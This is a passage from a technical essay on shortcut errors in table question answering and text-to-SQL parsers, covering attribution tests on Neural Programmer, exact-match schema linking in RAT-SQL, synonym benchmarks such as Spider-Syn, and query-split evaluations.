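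On real questions, about 36.9% of the operators the model selected matched the default program for the table. Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude that the model "relies significantly on the table". I don't think this number alone supports that conclusion. All 20 default programs start with reset, which does nothing at step one, and 18 of them end with print. A program for a real question that also starts with reset and ends with print matches at least two of the four operators in a typical default, regardless of how the question affected the middle two steps. In the 2016 version of the model, 69.3% of the programs that gave correct answers ended with print. If that share held for all questions, print would account for about 17 of the 36.9 percentage points.

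An operator that matches the default may also be the right one. For example, "Which nation won the most medals?" needs the default program for medal tables. A better comparison would be how often two different questions about the same table lead to the same operator. If that were also around 37%, the match with the default would be weak evidence that the parser ignored the question.

### A few words, and phrases without content

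In another test, Mudrakarta and colleagues ranked words by how often they had the highest attribution in a question, deleted all but the top few from every question, and measured accuracy. With a vocabulary of only five items, the model kept more than half of its original 33.5% accuracy. Four of the items are ordinary words, "many", "number", "after" and "total", and the fifth is a marker that the preprocessing adds when the question matches the table. The model also kept its column priors, so it had more information than these five items.

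The result partly reflects the dataset. Of the questions that the 2016 version answered correctly, 30.7% needed a count, and "many", "number" and "total" are good evidence that a question needs one. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *ROBUT* that counting questions in the same dataset usually start with "how many". Models fine-tuned on it often went wrong when the question began with "what is the quantity of" instead, which shows the same reliance on "how many" as the singer example.

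Because the model relies too heavily on a few words, adding phrases that leave a question's meaning unchanged can make it answer incorrectly. Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote four such phrases from words that triggered operators for no good reason, such as "not", which triggered next, last and min. They also tried two control phrases made of words with low attributions. Accuracy on the validation set was 33.5% without any added phrase.

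| Phrase | Accuracy with phrase before the question | Accuracy with phrase after it |
|---|---|---|
| in not many words | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| in not a lot of words | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| if its all the same | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| one way or another | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| please answer (control) | 32.3% | 30.7% |
| do you know (control) | 31.2% | 29.5% |

The study's headline accuracy of 3.3% combines the four attack phrases, counting a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly with each one. The table shows accuracy after adding a single phrase, which is still poor. The two control phrases combined leave accuracy at 27.1%, so some of the drop comes from adding any words at all. The rest is good evidence that the attributions identified words that really affect the model.

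The model also depends on words that should hardly matter. In "what ethnicity is at the top?" the word "at" triggered the operator `next`, and without "at" the answer was wrong. Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted words like "a", "at" and "the" from the questions that the model had answered correctly. About 15% of the answers became wrong, which lowered overall accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%. The test could only lower the score, because it left out wrong answers that the deletion might have fixed. The hand-made list of deleted stop words also includes "only", "from" and "by", which sometimes matter.

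### Tables in a different order

If the model answers "most gold medals" with the first row, it should fail when the rows move. Mudrakarta and colleagues tested it on altered versions of the WikiTableQuestions validation tables, which Pasupat and Liang had made for an earlier paper. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%, so nearly a third of the model's score depended on features of the original tables, such as the order of the rows.

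Newer models have the same weakness to different degrees. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the rows of WikiTableQuestions tables and left out questions about position, such as which region comes last. The accuracy of TAPEX, a pre-trained model that generates the answer directly, fell from 56.9% to 45.7%. GPT-3, prompted with two examples and tested on 200 questions, fell from 42.9% to 38.5%. TableFormer, which was designed to remove the bias from row and column positions, fell only from 51.0% to 50.9%. One likely cause is that the people who wrote the dataset's questions often used the first three or last two rows of a table.

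This particular shortcut has less room in text-to-SQL. Rows in a relational database have no fixed order, and a parser that receives only the schema doesn't see any rows. The nearest equivalent of first would be

```sql
SELECT nation FROM medals LIMIT 1
```

which returns one row and doesn't say which. A parser trained on gold queries has little reason to learn this for questions about a maximum. Default choices that depend on column names are more likely to carry over, because every parser sees the column names.

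### How far to trust the attributions

The attribution scores depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline input that carries no signal and gives an output near zero. In the medal example, an empty question gives a near-zero output for the operator `first`, but it isn't neutral in general, because the model responds to it with a complete program. The scores explain why the model moved away from that program. A different baseline could have produced a different default program and different scores.

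Padding may also be a poor choice for newer models. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reported that a language model's output was 1.12 for an input of 100 padding tokens and 0.07 for an input of 100 mask tokens, which stand for hidden words during pre-training. Most current parsers are autoregressive, meaning they generate text one token at a time, and they usually have no mask token. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), such models never learned to treat padding or a zero vector as missing information.

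More generally, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution methods with completeness and a form of linearity, such as integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at whether a model is sensitive to a feature. For example, let F = x(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 1. The output is 0 at both points, so x gets a score of zero, yet a small change to x at the input changes the output.

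The theorem is about the worst case over a rich class of models, so it doesn't imply that the scores for Neural Programmer are wrong, but it does mean that they need support from other tests. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on changed inputs, as the phrase, deletion and table tests do. The fall to 10.0% with the phrase "in not a lot of words" is therefore stronger evidence than the score of 0.98 for "gold".

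The other limits concern the model, Neural Programmer, which had no pre-training on ordinary text. The 2016 version got 53% of its training questions right but only about 34% of new ones, a sign of heavy overfitting. Large language models are trained on text that uses phrases like "in not many words" in many contexts, so such phrases probably lead them to make fewer errors. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, rewording the questions lowered GPT-3's accuracy by less than one percentage point, compared with 2.8 to 7.0 points for the four fine-tuned models.

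### Partial-input tests for current parsers

Running a trained model on an empty question is one kind of partial-input test. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the more common kind, which removes part of the input from both the training and test examples and trains a new model on what is left. For text-to-SQL, this would mean training a parser on schemas and gold queries with no questions. Its accuracy would show how much of the dataset a parser could get right without reading the question, whereas the empty-question test shows what one existing parser predicts when the question is missing.

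Searches of the preprint literature in October 2026 found neither kind of test on Spider, on BIRD or on any parser built on a large language model, though one may exist. Researchers have erased the question inside a parser based on T5, a pre-trained language model, but that is a different kind of test, of the model's internal states. *Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables* ran the reverse test in 2024 by removing the tables from 500 multiple-choice questions. All the models fell to nearly random accuracy, so they had needed the tables, but this test doesn't show whether they also needed the questions.

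A test on Spider would have to score each clause separately. The schema doesn't show that the user wants singers from the UK, so a parser that isn't given the question would nearly always get the full query wrong. It could still do well on the SELECT clause, like the parser in the singer example that always selects name.

A high score wouldn't prove that normal parsers ignore the question. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. On a standard dataset, a model that saw only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, and one that saw both was right 91% of the time. They then took examples that a model could solve from the second sentence alone and edited the first sentence so that the correct answer changed.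 The model that saw both sentences got about three quarters of the edited examples right, but only 42% of those where the answer changed from "neutral" to "follows". It had learned to use both sentences even though the second was often enough to answer the training examples.

A low score wouldn't show that the dataset is free of shortcuts either. On the same task, Feng and colleagues gave a model the second sentence plus the last noun of the first, which is useless to a human reader. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so the extra noun let the model solve 15% of the examples that had looked hard. In text-to-SQL, a parser that selects any column whose name appears in the question uses a shortcut that needs both inputs, so removing the question would hide it.

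Prompted language models pose a further difficulty, because an empty question is unlike anything they normally receive. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that inputs with erased or masked words tend to be out of distribution for instruction-tuned models, more so than for models fine-tuned for one task. A strange query for an empty question might therefore reveal little about how the parser handles real ones. It would be safer to follow Srikanth and Rudinger and find questions for which the default query is correct, change each question so that a different column or aggregate is correct, and count how often the parser's query changes too.

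The closest recent experiment on a text-to-SQL model is in *TinySQL* (2025), which introduces a dataset for studying how such models work internally. The experiment replaced table or column names in either the question or the schema and left everything else unchanged. If the model still performed well, it was probably not using the names in that part of the input. One of the smallest models took table names from the schema and column names from the question. Its training questions used the same names as the schema, so it could copy a column name from the question without checking that the table had that column.

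## Columns chosen because their names match words in the question

A parser that copies column names from the question, as the small model in *TinySQL* did, can find many of the correct columns on Spider, because Spider's questions often contain the names of the columns in the gold query. Users who have never seen the schema are less likely to use those names, so a parser that has mostly learned to match words may choose the wrong column.

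### Why Spider's questions contain column names

Spider's annotators knew SQL and could see the schema when they wrote their questions. Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *Improving Generalization in Semantic Parsing by Increasing Natural Language Variation*, point out that this process encouraged annotators to be clear and explicit, which led them to mention columns by name. They give an example from a driving school's database, in which two versions of a question have the same gold query. One asks about a customer "with a first name as Rylan and a last name as Goodwin", which repeats the column names first_name and last_name. The other is "How long did Rylan Goodwin's lesson last?"

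Deng, Awadallah and colleagues (2020), in *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL*, counted how often a question names every column that its gold query compares with a value, such as country in `country = 'UK'`. The share was 39.2% on Spider. Among eight older datasets, the highest share was 11.4%, GeoQuery had 3.9%, and three had none. The count doesn't cover the SELECT clause, where the overlap is probably higher because Spider's annotators had to specify what to return.

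### From a shared word to an input feature

Many parsers don't have to discover these matches by themselves. A preprocessing step called exact-match schema linking finds them and passes them to the parser as an extra input. Wang, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *RAT-SQL*, describe how this works in their parser:

1. A program lists every phrase of one to five words in the question, after reducing words to their base forms, so that "singers" becomes "singer".
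2. It compares each phrase with every table and column name. A phrase that equals the whole name is an exact match, and a phrase that equals part of it is a partial match.
3. It labels each pair of a question word and a table or column as an exact match, a partial match or no match.
4. The parser turns each label into a vector, which it learns during training, and uses that vector when it relates the word to the column.

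*An Investigation Between Schema Linking and Text-to-SQL Performance* (2021) describes a program that tries longer phrases first and chooses the column when a phrase matches both a column and a table.

In the question "What is the average age of singers from the UK?", "age" is an exact match for the age column and "singers" for the singer table. "UK" doesn't match any column or table name. RAT-SQL has a separate kind of link for such words, which connects them to any column that contains them as a value.

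The last step takes place in the parser's attention layers, where each part of the input draws information from the other parts. For question word i and column j, the attention score is

eᵢⱼ = xᵢW_Q (xⱼW_K + rᵢⱼ)ᵀ / √d

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors for the word and the column, W_Q and W_K are learned matrices, d is the length of the vectors being compared, and rᵢⱼ is the vector for the match label. A softmax turns the scores into weights by exponentiating and normalizing them. If the exact-match label adds 2 more to a column's score than the no-match label would, the column's weight relative to an unmatched column becomes e², or about 7.4, times as large. RAT-SQL uses the match labels in each of its eight attention layers and again when it selects a column for the query.

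Wang and colleagues added the labels because ordinary attention did not respond to matching words in their experiments, even when the word and the column name started with identical vectors. The parser came to depend on the labels, and in a version without links to database values, removing the name links lowered exact match accuracy on Spider from 55.1% to 40.4%.

### When the match points to the wrong column

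The label records only that a word and a column name are similar, not the word's role in the sentence. One Spider question asks which model of car with four cylinders has the largest horsepower, and two tables have a column called "model". Both columns get the same label, so the parser needs other information to choose between them. RAT-SQL linked "model" to the right column.

A partial match can be a bigger problem. In the song query that Codex got wrong, exact-match linking would favour Name over the correct column, song_name.

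Deng and colleagues found that RAT-SQL with a BERT encoder made a similar mistake. Given a question about the names of tournaments with more than 10 matches, the parser selected first_name, which holds players' first names, instead of tourney_name. The word "name" partly matches both columns, and "tournament" doesn't match "tourney".

Of the queries that RAT-SQL got wrong on Spider's development set, 39% had a wrong, missing or extra column in the SELECT clause. Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to the limits of their linking method, but add that some questions don't specify which columns to return.

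Word matching can also produce an aggregate that nobody asked for. One Spider database has a stadium table with a column called average, which stores average attendance. Gan, Chen and Purver (2023), in *Re-appraising the Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL*, report that existing parsers tend to sort the stadiums with the first of these clauses instead of the second:

```sql
ORDER BY avg(average)
ORDER BY average
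```

The parser uses the word "average" twice, once to find the column and once to choose the function. Something similar seems to happen in the average-score query from BIRD, which took the average of AvgScrWrite.

Their remedy gives each question word a single label. A word that matches a column gets a column label, so "average" gets an aggregate label only if it matches no column. The parser can then learn during training that AVG usually goes with an aggregate label. This corrected the stadium query and raised the accuracy of one version of RAT-SQL from 75.5% to 76.4%. However, the rule could also hide an aggregate the user wants, for instance if the question asks for the mean, over all stadiums, of the column that matches "average".

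### Tests with fewer matching words

Spider-Syn is a version of Spider that uses synonyms in place of question words that match the schema. For *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2021), four graduate students rewrote Spider's questions by hand, for example changing "country" to "nation" or "population" to "number of people". They changed 5,672 of the 8,034 questions in the training and development sets, usually replacing one word or phrase. They left "id", "age", "name" and "year" alone because these are the standard words for what they describe. The gold queries stayed the same.

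To build Spider-Realistic, Deng and colleagues chose 508 Spider development questions whose gold queries compare a column with a value or use one in a clause such as ORDER BY. They removed or paraphrased the names of those columns in the questions. "How many pets have a greater weight than 10?" became "How many pets are over 10 lbs?" They kept the names of columns that appear in the SELECT clause, so the dataset tests the choice of those columns only indirectly.

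Spider-DK tests parsers on questions that rely on unstated knowledge. In *Exploring Underexplored Limitations of Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Generalization*, Gan, Chen and Purver (2021) took 535 examples from the development set and modified 265 of them, sometimes changing the gold query too. A question about dogs became one about abandoned dogs, which requires the condition `abandoned_y = 1`.

These are the exact match scores of RAT-SQL with BERT, trained on the original Spider questions:

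| Test | Questions | Original Spider | Changed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Syn | 1,034 | 69.7% | 48.2% |
| Spider-Realistic | 508 | 69.8% on all 1,034 questions | 58.1% |
| Spider-DK | 535 | 73.3% | 40.9% |

The drop on Spider-Realistic is not a direct comparison, because the 508 questions selected for it were harder to begin with. Spider-Syn gives the cleanest comparison because it uses the whole development set and the same gold queries. RAT-SQL without BERT fell even further on Spider-Syn, from 62.7% to 33.6%.

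Gan and colleagues also scored each part of the query on Spider-Syn. The F1 score for the SELECT clause fell from 0.910 to 0.699, while the WHERE score fell from 0.772 to 0.715. The score for SQL keywords barely changed, from 0.897 to 0.876. Even ignoring aggregates, the SELECT score fell from 0.926 to 0.712. The parser therefore kept most of the query's structure but chose the wrong columns more often. This happened even though Spider-Syn left "name" unchanged, which is one of the most natural words for asking what to return.

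Some of the new questions are less exact than the originals. In one, "puppy" replaces "dog", but the gold query still counts all dogs. The whole dataset has only 27 such changes to database values, so they can't explain much of the drop.

Spider-DK mixes word matching with other problems. In one of its categories, a question asks for a teacher's name and the gold query returns both firstname and lastname. RAT-SQL with BERT got only 3.9% of the questions in this category right. The low score may be partly a matter of convention, as with the airline and car maker queries. In the question about abandoned dogs, "abandoned" partly matches abandoned_y, yet a version of RAT-SQL with a different pre-trained encoder left the condition out. The category closest to the stadium error includes a question about a "max speed" above 1000. Gan and colleagues explain that parsers may write max(max_speed) because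 "max" usually calls for MAX in the training data. RAT-SQL with BERT got 30.3% of this category right.

Spider-Syn and Spider-Realistic remove the cue and mostly keep the meaning, which is close to the third condition for a shortcut error. But they start with questions that parsers often get right, so a drop in accuracy shows that the parser needs matching words to find the right column, not that a match leads it to a wrong one. The stadium and max_speed queries are better evidence that matches mislead the parser, because the matching word is present and seems to cause the error.

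### Synonyms in training or in the schema

The obvious remedy is to train on questions with synonyms. Another is to leave the parser as it is and add synonyms to the schema. In that method, a program checks whether the question contains any of the synonyms listed for a column. If it does, the program gives the parser that synonym in place of the column's usual name, which restores the match. Gan and colleagues tried both with RAT-SQL and BERT, and measured exact match accuracy:

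| Method | Spider | Spider-Syn |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.7% | 48.2% |
| Training on Spider-Syn | 67.8% | 59.9% |
| Training on both datasets | 68.1% | 58.0% |
| Training on synonyms generated by BERT | 68.7% | 58.5% |
| Schema with the synonyms from Spider-Syn | 67.4% | 62.6% |
| Schema with automatically chosen synonyms | 68.7% | 56.0% |

Training on Spider-Syn recovers more than half of the lost accuracy. The parser may have learned some of the test synonyms in training, because 35% of the replacements in the development set also appear in the training set. But training on synonyms that BERT generated from the original questions recovers nearly as much, so learning the test's vocabulary probably isn't the main reason.

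Training on synonyms chosen by a program can lower a parser's accuracy if the synonyms are poor. In another experiment, the program picked words with similar vectors without considering the sentence, and it replaced "courses" with "trajectory". Training on these questions reduced accuracy to 48.7% on Spider and 27.7% on Spider-Syn, both far below the results of standard training.

Adding synonyms to the schema gives the highest score on Spider-Syn, but the method was given the same synonyms the test uses, which Gan and colleagues call an ideal case. On two other test sets, whose synonyms were generated by programs, adding the Spider-Syn list lowered the parser's accuracy from 48.8% to 44.5% and from 38.0% to 34.2%. A company that adds synonyms to its own schema would therefore need to know which words its users choose.

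Both methods lowered accuracy on the original questions by about two points, or 20 to 24 of the 1,034. Training on Spider-Syn probably does this because it teaches the parser to rely less on matching words, which still help on the original questions. Some of the drop could also be chance, since the standard deviation was 0.8 points when Deng and colleagues trained RAT-SQL with BERT three times.

The schema method needs no new training, so its loss of accuracy must have another cause. The added synonyms can create false matches. If "state" is listed as a synonym for "country", a question about an American state could lead the program to rename the country column "state", and the parser would then match the question to the wrong column.

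### Removing the match labels

By 2023 there was a simpler option. Gan and colleagues removed exact-match linking altogether and let the encoder relate the question to the schema. The result depended on the encoder:

| Version of RAT-SQL | Spider, with labels | Spider, without labels | Spider-Syn, with labels | Spider-Syn, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate encoders | 62.7% | 51.9% | 33.9% | 39.1% |
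| One shared encoder | 62.2% | 58.4% | 32.1% | 42.6% |
| BERT | 69.7% | 69.3% | 48.2% | 52.7% |
| GAP | 71.8% | 71.7% | 54.6% | 58.7% |

The original RAT-SQL uses separate encoders for the question, the tables and the columns, so the word "singer" in the question and the table name singer may get very different vectors. The labels make up for this. A shared encoder gives the two words similar vectors from the start. The pre-trained encoders BERT and GAP also process the question and schema together, and they have already learned from other text which words have similar meanings.

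With a pre-trained encoder, the labels barely improve accuracy on Spider and lower it by more than four points on Spider-Syn. They also make parsers more sensitive to typing errors. Adding a letter to the end of longer words in table and column names lowered the BERT version's accuracy to 54.8% with the labels but only to 66.2% without them.

Removing the labels may also keep synonym training from lowering accuracy. A parser trained with synonym questions scored 68.1% on Spider with the labels and 69.7% without them, the same score as with standard training. This fits the explanation that synonym questions make the labels less reliable, and that a parser without the labels has less to unlearn. However, these are the best scores each version achieved, so small differences don't mean much.

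The BERT version scores 21.5 points lower on Spider-Syn than on Spider with the labels, and 16.6 points lower without them. The labels therefore account for less than a quarter of the gap. An encoder can detect matching words without a label, and it can learn from Spider that a column whose name matches a word in the question is usually the right one.

Deng and colleagues tried to reduce this reliance on matching names by changing the encoder's pretraining. They trained it on about 120,000 Wikipedia tables paired with sentences describing them. A sentence might mention "1995" without the word "year", and the encoder had to work out that it referred to the Year column. When RAT-SQL used this encoder instead of BERT and was given only the database schema, not its contents, execution accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.2% on Spider and from 52.4% to 60.3% on Spider-Realistic. The improvement was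 larger on Spider-Realistic, whose questions contain fewer column names, as one would expect if the encoder had learned to do without them.

### More varied questions

Synonyms are only one way a user's question can differ from an annotator's. "Where do most people live?" and "Which cities have the largest population?" can ask for the same thing without sharing any important words. Saparina and Lapata had ChatGPT rewrite Spider's training questions by leaving out unnecessary details, substituting words or rephrasing the whole question. This roughly doubled the training set, to 14,954 examples, for about $7.50. In a sample of 100 rewritten questions, they judged 6 wrong.

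They trained three parsers based on the language model T5 with the extra questions and tested them on the reworded questions in Dr.Spider, a robustness benchmark. Execution accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.3% for PICARD and from 69.3% to 72.5% for RESDSQL. Synonym training had lowered RAT-SQL's accuracy on the original Spider questions, but here it barely changed. PICARD stayed at 79.3% and RESDSQL went from 84.1% to 84.0%. The new training set still included the original questions, so the parsers could keep using whatever worked on those questions.

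Saparina and Lapata also compared their questions with those from Spider-Syn, using the same amount of training data and the basic T5 parser. Training on Spider-Syn raised the parser's accuracy on Dr.Spider's reworded questions only from 58.9% to 59.2%, while training on their more varied questions raised it to about 63%. On GeoQuery, the parser scored 54.4% with standard training, 49.5% with Spider-Syn and 60.4% with the varied questions. Training on synonyms does not seem to help a parser much with other changes in wording.

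RESDSQL lost 15.4 points when the Dr.Spider questions changed, and it still lost 12.1 with the varied questions. Column names don't account for all of the remaining loss, because the benchmark also rewords aggregates and database values.

### Word matching with large language models

Large language models usually receive the question and schema as ordinary text, with no labels marking matches between them. *Extractive Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL* (2025) describes two main approaches to linking in newer systems. In one, a language model writes out the relevant tables or columns. In the other, an encoder reads the question and schema together and classifies each table and column as relevant or not. This encoder resembles the one that replaced the match labels in RAT-SQL.

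Word matching is still used to shorten prompts. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* tested a filter that keeps a table only if a word from its name or column names appears in the question or in the outside knowledge that BIRD supplies. If no table matches, the filter keeps them all. With this filter, Llama-3.3-70B's execution accuracy on BIRD fell by 4.24 percentage points, from 54.69% to 50.46%. The model got 102 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the filter, and got 37 right that it had previously missed.

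This was the only significant loss from the filter. In the seven other runs, which used smaller models, accuracy changed by between −2.35 and +1.69 points, and none of these changes was significant after correction for multiple tests. For 12.8% of the questions, the filter removed at least one table that the gold query needed, so the model couldn't select columns from it. BIRD's schemas fit in the prompt without filtering, so there was little to gain from removing tables.

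A second filter used a sentence encoder to compare the meaning of the question with the meanings of the table descriptions. It removed a needed table for 8.3% of the questions, less often than the first filter did. With this filter, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's accuracy was 0.39 points lower than with no filter, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

These results show that word overlap is a poor basis for discarding tables, but not how Llama chooses among the columns it can see. A synonym test like Spider-Syn would be better evidence of that. Saparina and Lapata's closest result is for a March 2023 version of ChatGPT, whose score fell from 73.8% to 57.9% when Dr.Spider's questions changed. That was the largest drop among the systems they tested, but the model is too old to be a good guide to current ones.

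### How much a matching word should count

Wang and colleagues defend the use of matching words as the most explicit evidence of which column a question refers to. Database designers name columns after what they contain, and a user who asks for a singer's age usually wants the age column. Before parsers had pre-trained encoders, ignoring these matches made them much less accurate.

How strongly a name match indicates the intended column depends on how often people use column names in their questions. Suppose, for illustration, that a question in the training data contains the intended column's name 90% of the time and any given other column's name 10% of the time. A match then multiplies the odds that a column is the intended one by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the absence of a match multiplies them by 0.1/0.9 = 1/9.

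Now suppose real users name the intended column only 30% of the time, while the figure for other columns stays at 10%. A match should then multiply the odds that a column is the intended one by 3, and the absence of a match should multiply them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. A match is still useful evidence for a column, but its absence is only very weak evidence against it.

A parser that keeps the weights from its training data will give too much weight both to a name match and to the lack of one. These errors compound when the question matches the name of a wrong column but not the right one. If the two columns are otherwise equally likely, the parser favours the wrong one by 81 to 1, when the odds should be about 4 to 1. Other words in the question, such as "of the song" after "name", might be enough to overcome odds of 4 to 1, but they are much less likely to overcome 81 to 1.

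## Query patterns and associations remembered from training data

A parser that gives matching words too much weight still builds its query from the question and the schema, but a parser can also recall much of the query from its training data. For example, if the training data contains many questions about the average age of singers from a given country, the parser can answer a question about singers from Belgium by recalling SELECT AVG(age) FROM singer WHERE country = … and filling in "Belgium". The answer is right, but it doesn't show whether the parser could have built the query without having been trained on it.

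Several kinds of memory can produce such a query, and they call for different tests:

- **Remembering a test item.** The parser's training data included the test question and its gold query, or at least the database, so its score is a poor guide to how it handles new ones.
- **Reusing a frequent pattern.** The parser writes a familiar query with new values or names in it, even when the question needs a different one.
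- **Carrying over an association between words.** A word such as "total" brings in SUM, whatever the rest of the question asks for.

### Splitting the data by question or by query

*Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) showed that the usual way of dividing a dataset, a question split, lets a parser succeed by recalling queries. A question split assigns each question-query pair to a set separately. "What is the average age of singers from the UK?" can be in the training set and "How old are Spanish singers on average?" in the test set, although their gold queries differ only in the country. A query split first replaces values such as 'UK' with variables, then puts all questions with the same resulting query in the same set, so the parser never sees a test query during training.

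To find out how far recall alone can go, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues built a baseline that cannot write a new query:

1. A program turns the training queries into templates, with slots for the values.
2. A recurrent network reads the question and labels each word as unused or as the value for a slot, such as city1.
3. A second, small network picks one template, based on the first network's states at the two ends of the question.
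4. The labelled words fill the template's slots.

They compared it with several parsers, including an encoder-decoder model that can copy words from the question. The table gives the share of queries that matched the gold query:

| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Template baseline, question split | Copying parser, question split | Copying parser, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 21.7 | 80% | 70% | 0% |
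| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95% | 100% | 4% |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46% | 51% | 32% |
| Scholar (publications) | 4.2 | 52% | 59% | 5% |
| GeoQuery | 3.6 | 57% | 71% | 20% |
| Academic (publications) | 1.1 | 0% | 81% | 74% |

The baseline scores zero on every query split by design, yet it beat all the other parsers on Advising's question split, where a parser can score 80% without being able to compose a query. Academic is the exception because it has almost as many distinct queries as questions, so its two splits are nearly the same.

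A parser can score low on the query split by reusing old queries or by writing nonsense, so Finegan-Dollak and colleagues sorted the copying parser's outputs. On Advising's query split, 675 of 705 outputs were the same as some other query in the dataset apart from the values, and only 5 were correct. On ATIS, 68 of 347 outputs matched another query in this way, while 111 were correct and 162 matched no known query. Some of those 162 recombined parts of queries from training, which a parser has to do to succeed on this split.

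The copying parser's results are the clearest evidence of pattern reuse. It had no pre-training and never saw the test queries, so it can't have remembered them, and the test questions came from the same domain as the training questions. It is less clear that frequency causes the reuse. When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues kept only one question per query in four of the datasets, accuracy on the query split stayed the same or fell, but doing so also removed most of the training data. Advising, for example, has 4,570 questions but only 211 distinct queries.

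A query split still leaves some patterns in both sets, because it keeps the names of tables and columns. A query for the name of a singer aged 38 and a query for the country of a singer with 900 songs sold count as different, although they have the same form. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) masks the names as well, so both queries become

```sql
SELECT ATTRIBUTE FROM TABLE WHERE ATTRIBUTE = NUMERIC
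```

and go into the same set. The difference matters most for repetitive datasets. In WikiSQL, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues found that more than half of the queries select one column under one condition.

Spider uses different databases for training and testing. Yu and colleagues chose this design partly because earlier models could get even complex queries right by memorising templates for a single database. The split prevents a parser from recalling whole queries for the test databases, but the parser can still recall the form of a query.

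Pre-trained models handle new queries better. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) tested the smaller T5-Base model on a template split of Spider that masked only values. T5-Base got 53.9% of the queries right when they contained an element it hadn't seen in training, such as a new column, and 61.6% of the rest. These scores are far above the near-zero scores of 2018, but they come from a different dataset, so the gap doesn't measure how much pre-training helps.

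### From Spider to other datasets

A parser can do well on Spider's unseen databases and still depend on the habits of Spider's annotators. Suhr, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Unexplored Generalization Challenges for Cross-Database Semantic Parsing*, trained a parser on Spider and WikiSQL and tested it on eight older datasets. Its execution accuracy was 69.0% on Spider and 41.6% on GeoQuery. It scored between 8% and 25% on three others and below 4% on the remaining four, including Advising and ATIS.

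Unlike the Spider score, the scores for the older datasets leave out questions whose gold query returns an empty result. With those questions included, the parser scored 45.2% on Restaurants, but a parser that always returned an empty result would have scored 51.6%.

Suhr and colleagues examined 20 predictions from each of the older datasets. The most common error, in 40% of them, was to compare a value with the wrong column, for example by looking for "James Bond" among directors' names instead of film titles. Another 20% returned the wrong column. For "how many people live in austin", the parser counted rows of the city table, as the "how many" rule would predict, instead of returning the population column. A further 26.9% returned a reasonable column, but not the one usually used in the dataset. For "papers from 2014", the parser returned titles, but the gold query returns ID numbers.

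The parser had no training examples from the test databases, so it wasn't recalling their gold queries. The experiment can't separate the other possible causes, because a new dataset brings unfamiliar words, new query forms and different conventions together, and sometimes a much larger schema. ATIS has 32 tables, and the parser's simplified form of SQL could express only 17.3% of ATIS's gold queries.

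A later test shows that a parser can adapt to a new database with little extra training. In *Domain Adaptation of a State of the Art Text-to-SQL Model*, Manotas, Vo and colleagues (2023) trained the larger T5-Large on Spider, where its execution accuracy was 68.7%. On three databases outside Spider, about staff, warehouse sales and invoices, its best scores were 44.8%, 20.0% and 13.0%. Further training on 99 to 146 examples from each database raised them to 70.5%, 62.5% and 56.5%. The test sets for these databases had only 40 to 78 questions, so their scores are imprecise.

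Some of that improvement must come from facts that no parser could have inferred, and failing to guess such facts is not a shortcut error. In the invoice database, for example, an "outstanding" invoice is one with any of five status codes and a "Y" in another column.

### Simple questions that strong parsers fail

Questions from outside datasets are often hard, so failures on easy questions are more revealing. In *Testing Cross-Database Semantic Parsers Using Canonical Utterances*, Lent, Yavuz and colleagues (2021) used a grammar to generate simple questions together with their SQL queries. Each question concerns one table and tests one part of SQL, with as little else as possible. Volunteers who knew SQL checked 40 of the pairs and judged that the question and query had the same meaning in 97.5% of them.

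The four parsers they tested had exact match scores of 68% to 73% on Spider's development set. On the generated questions, their averages were 43% to 56%. For questions that only ask for columns, accuracy depended on the number of columns:

| Columns requested | BRIDGE | RAT-SQL with RoBERTa | RAT-SQL with GraPPa | RAT-SQL with GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 52.3% | 70.8% | 85.4% |
| 2 | 60.9% | 68.8% | 81.0% | 88.9% |
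| 3 | 68.3% | 63.4% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| 4 | 21.0% | 32.5% | 61.0% | 81.8% |
| 5 or 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding a fifth column makes a query longer but hardly more difficult, so the result is consistent with parsers reusing the query lengths in their training data. Lent and colleagues relate it to neural networks' known difficulty with unfamiliar lengths. Still, a fall from 81.8% to zero looks more like a fixed limit than a gradual decline. Counting the SELECT clauses with five or more columns in the training data would help explain the fall.

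The parsers also failed on almost all questions that required a HAVING clause, and they got only 3% to 16% of those with two conditions joined by AND right. Since all four parsers scored close to zero, the test itself may be partly responsible. Under exact match, a difference in style between the grammar and Spider could lower every score.

One question asked for students' names, IDs, departments and total credits. The tot_cred column already holds each student's total, but three of the four parsers wrote Sum(tot_cred). This looks like an association between "total" and SUM, much like the unneeded AVG in the BIRD query about average writing scores. RAT-SQL with RoBERTa also added GROUP BY student.ID, which would give the correct result if each student has one row, because each sum would equal the stored total. In SQLite, the database system that Spider uses, the other two queries would add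 up everyone's credits and return a single row.

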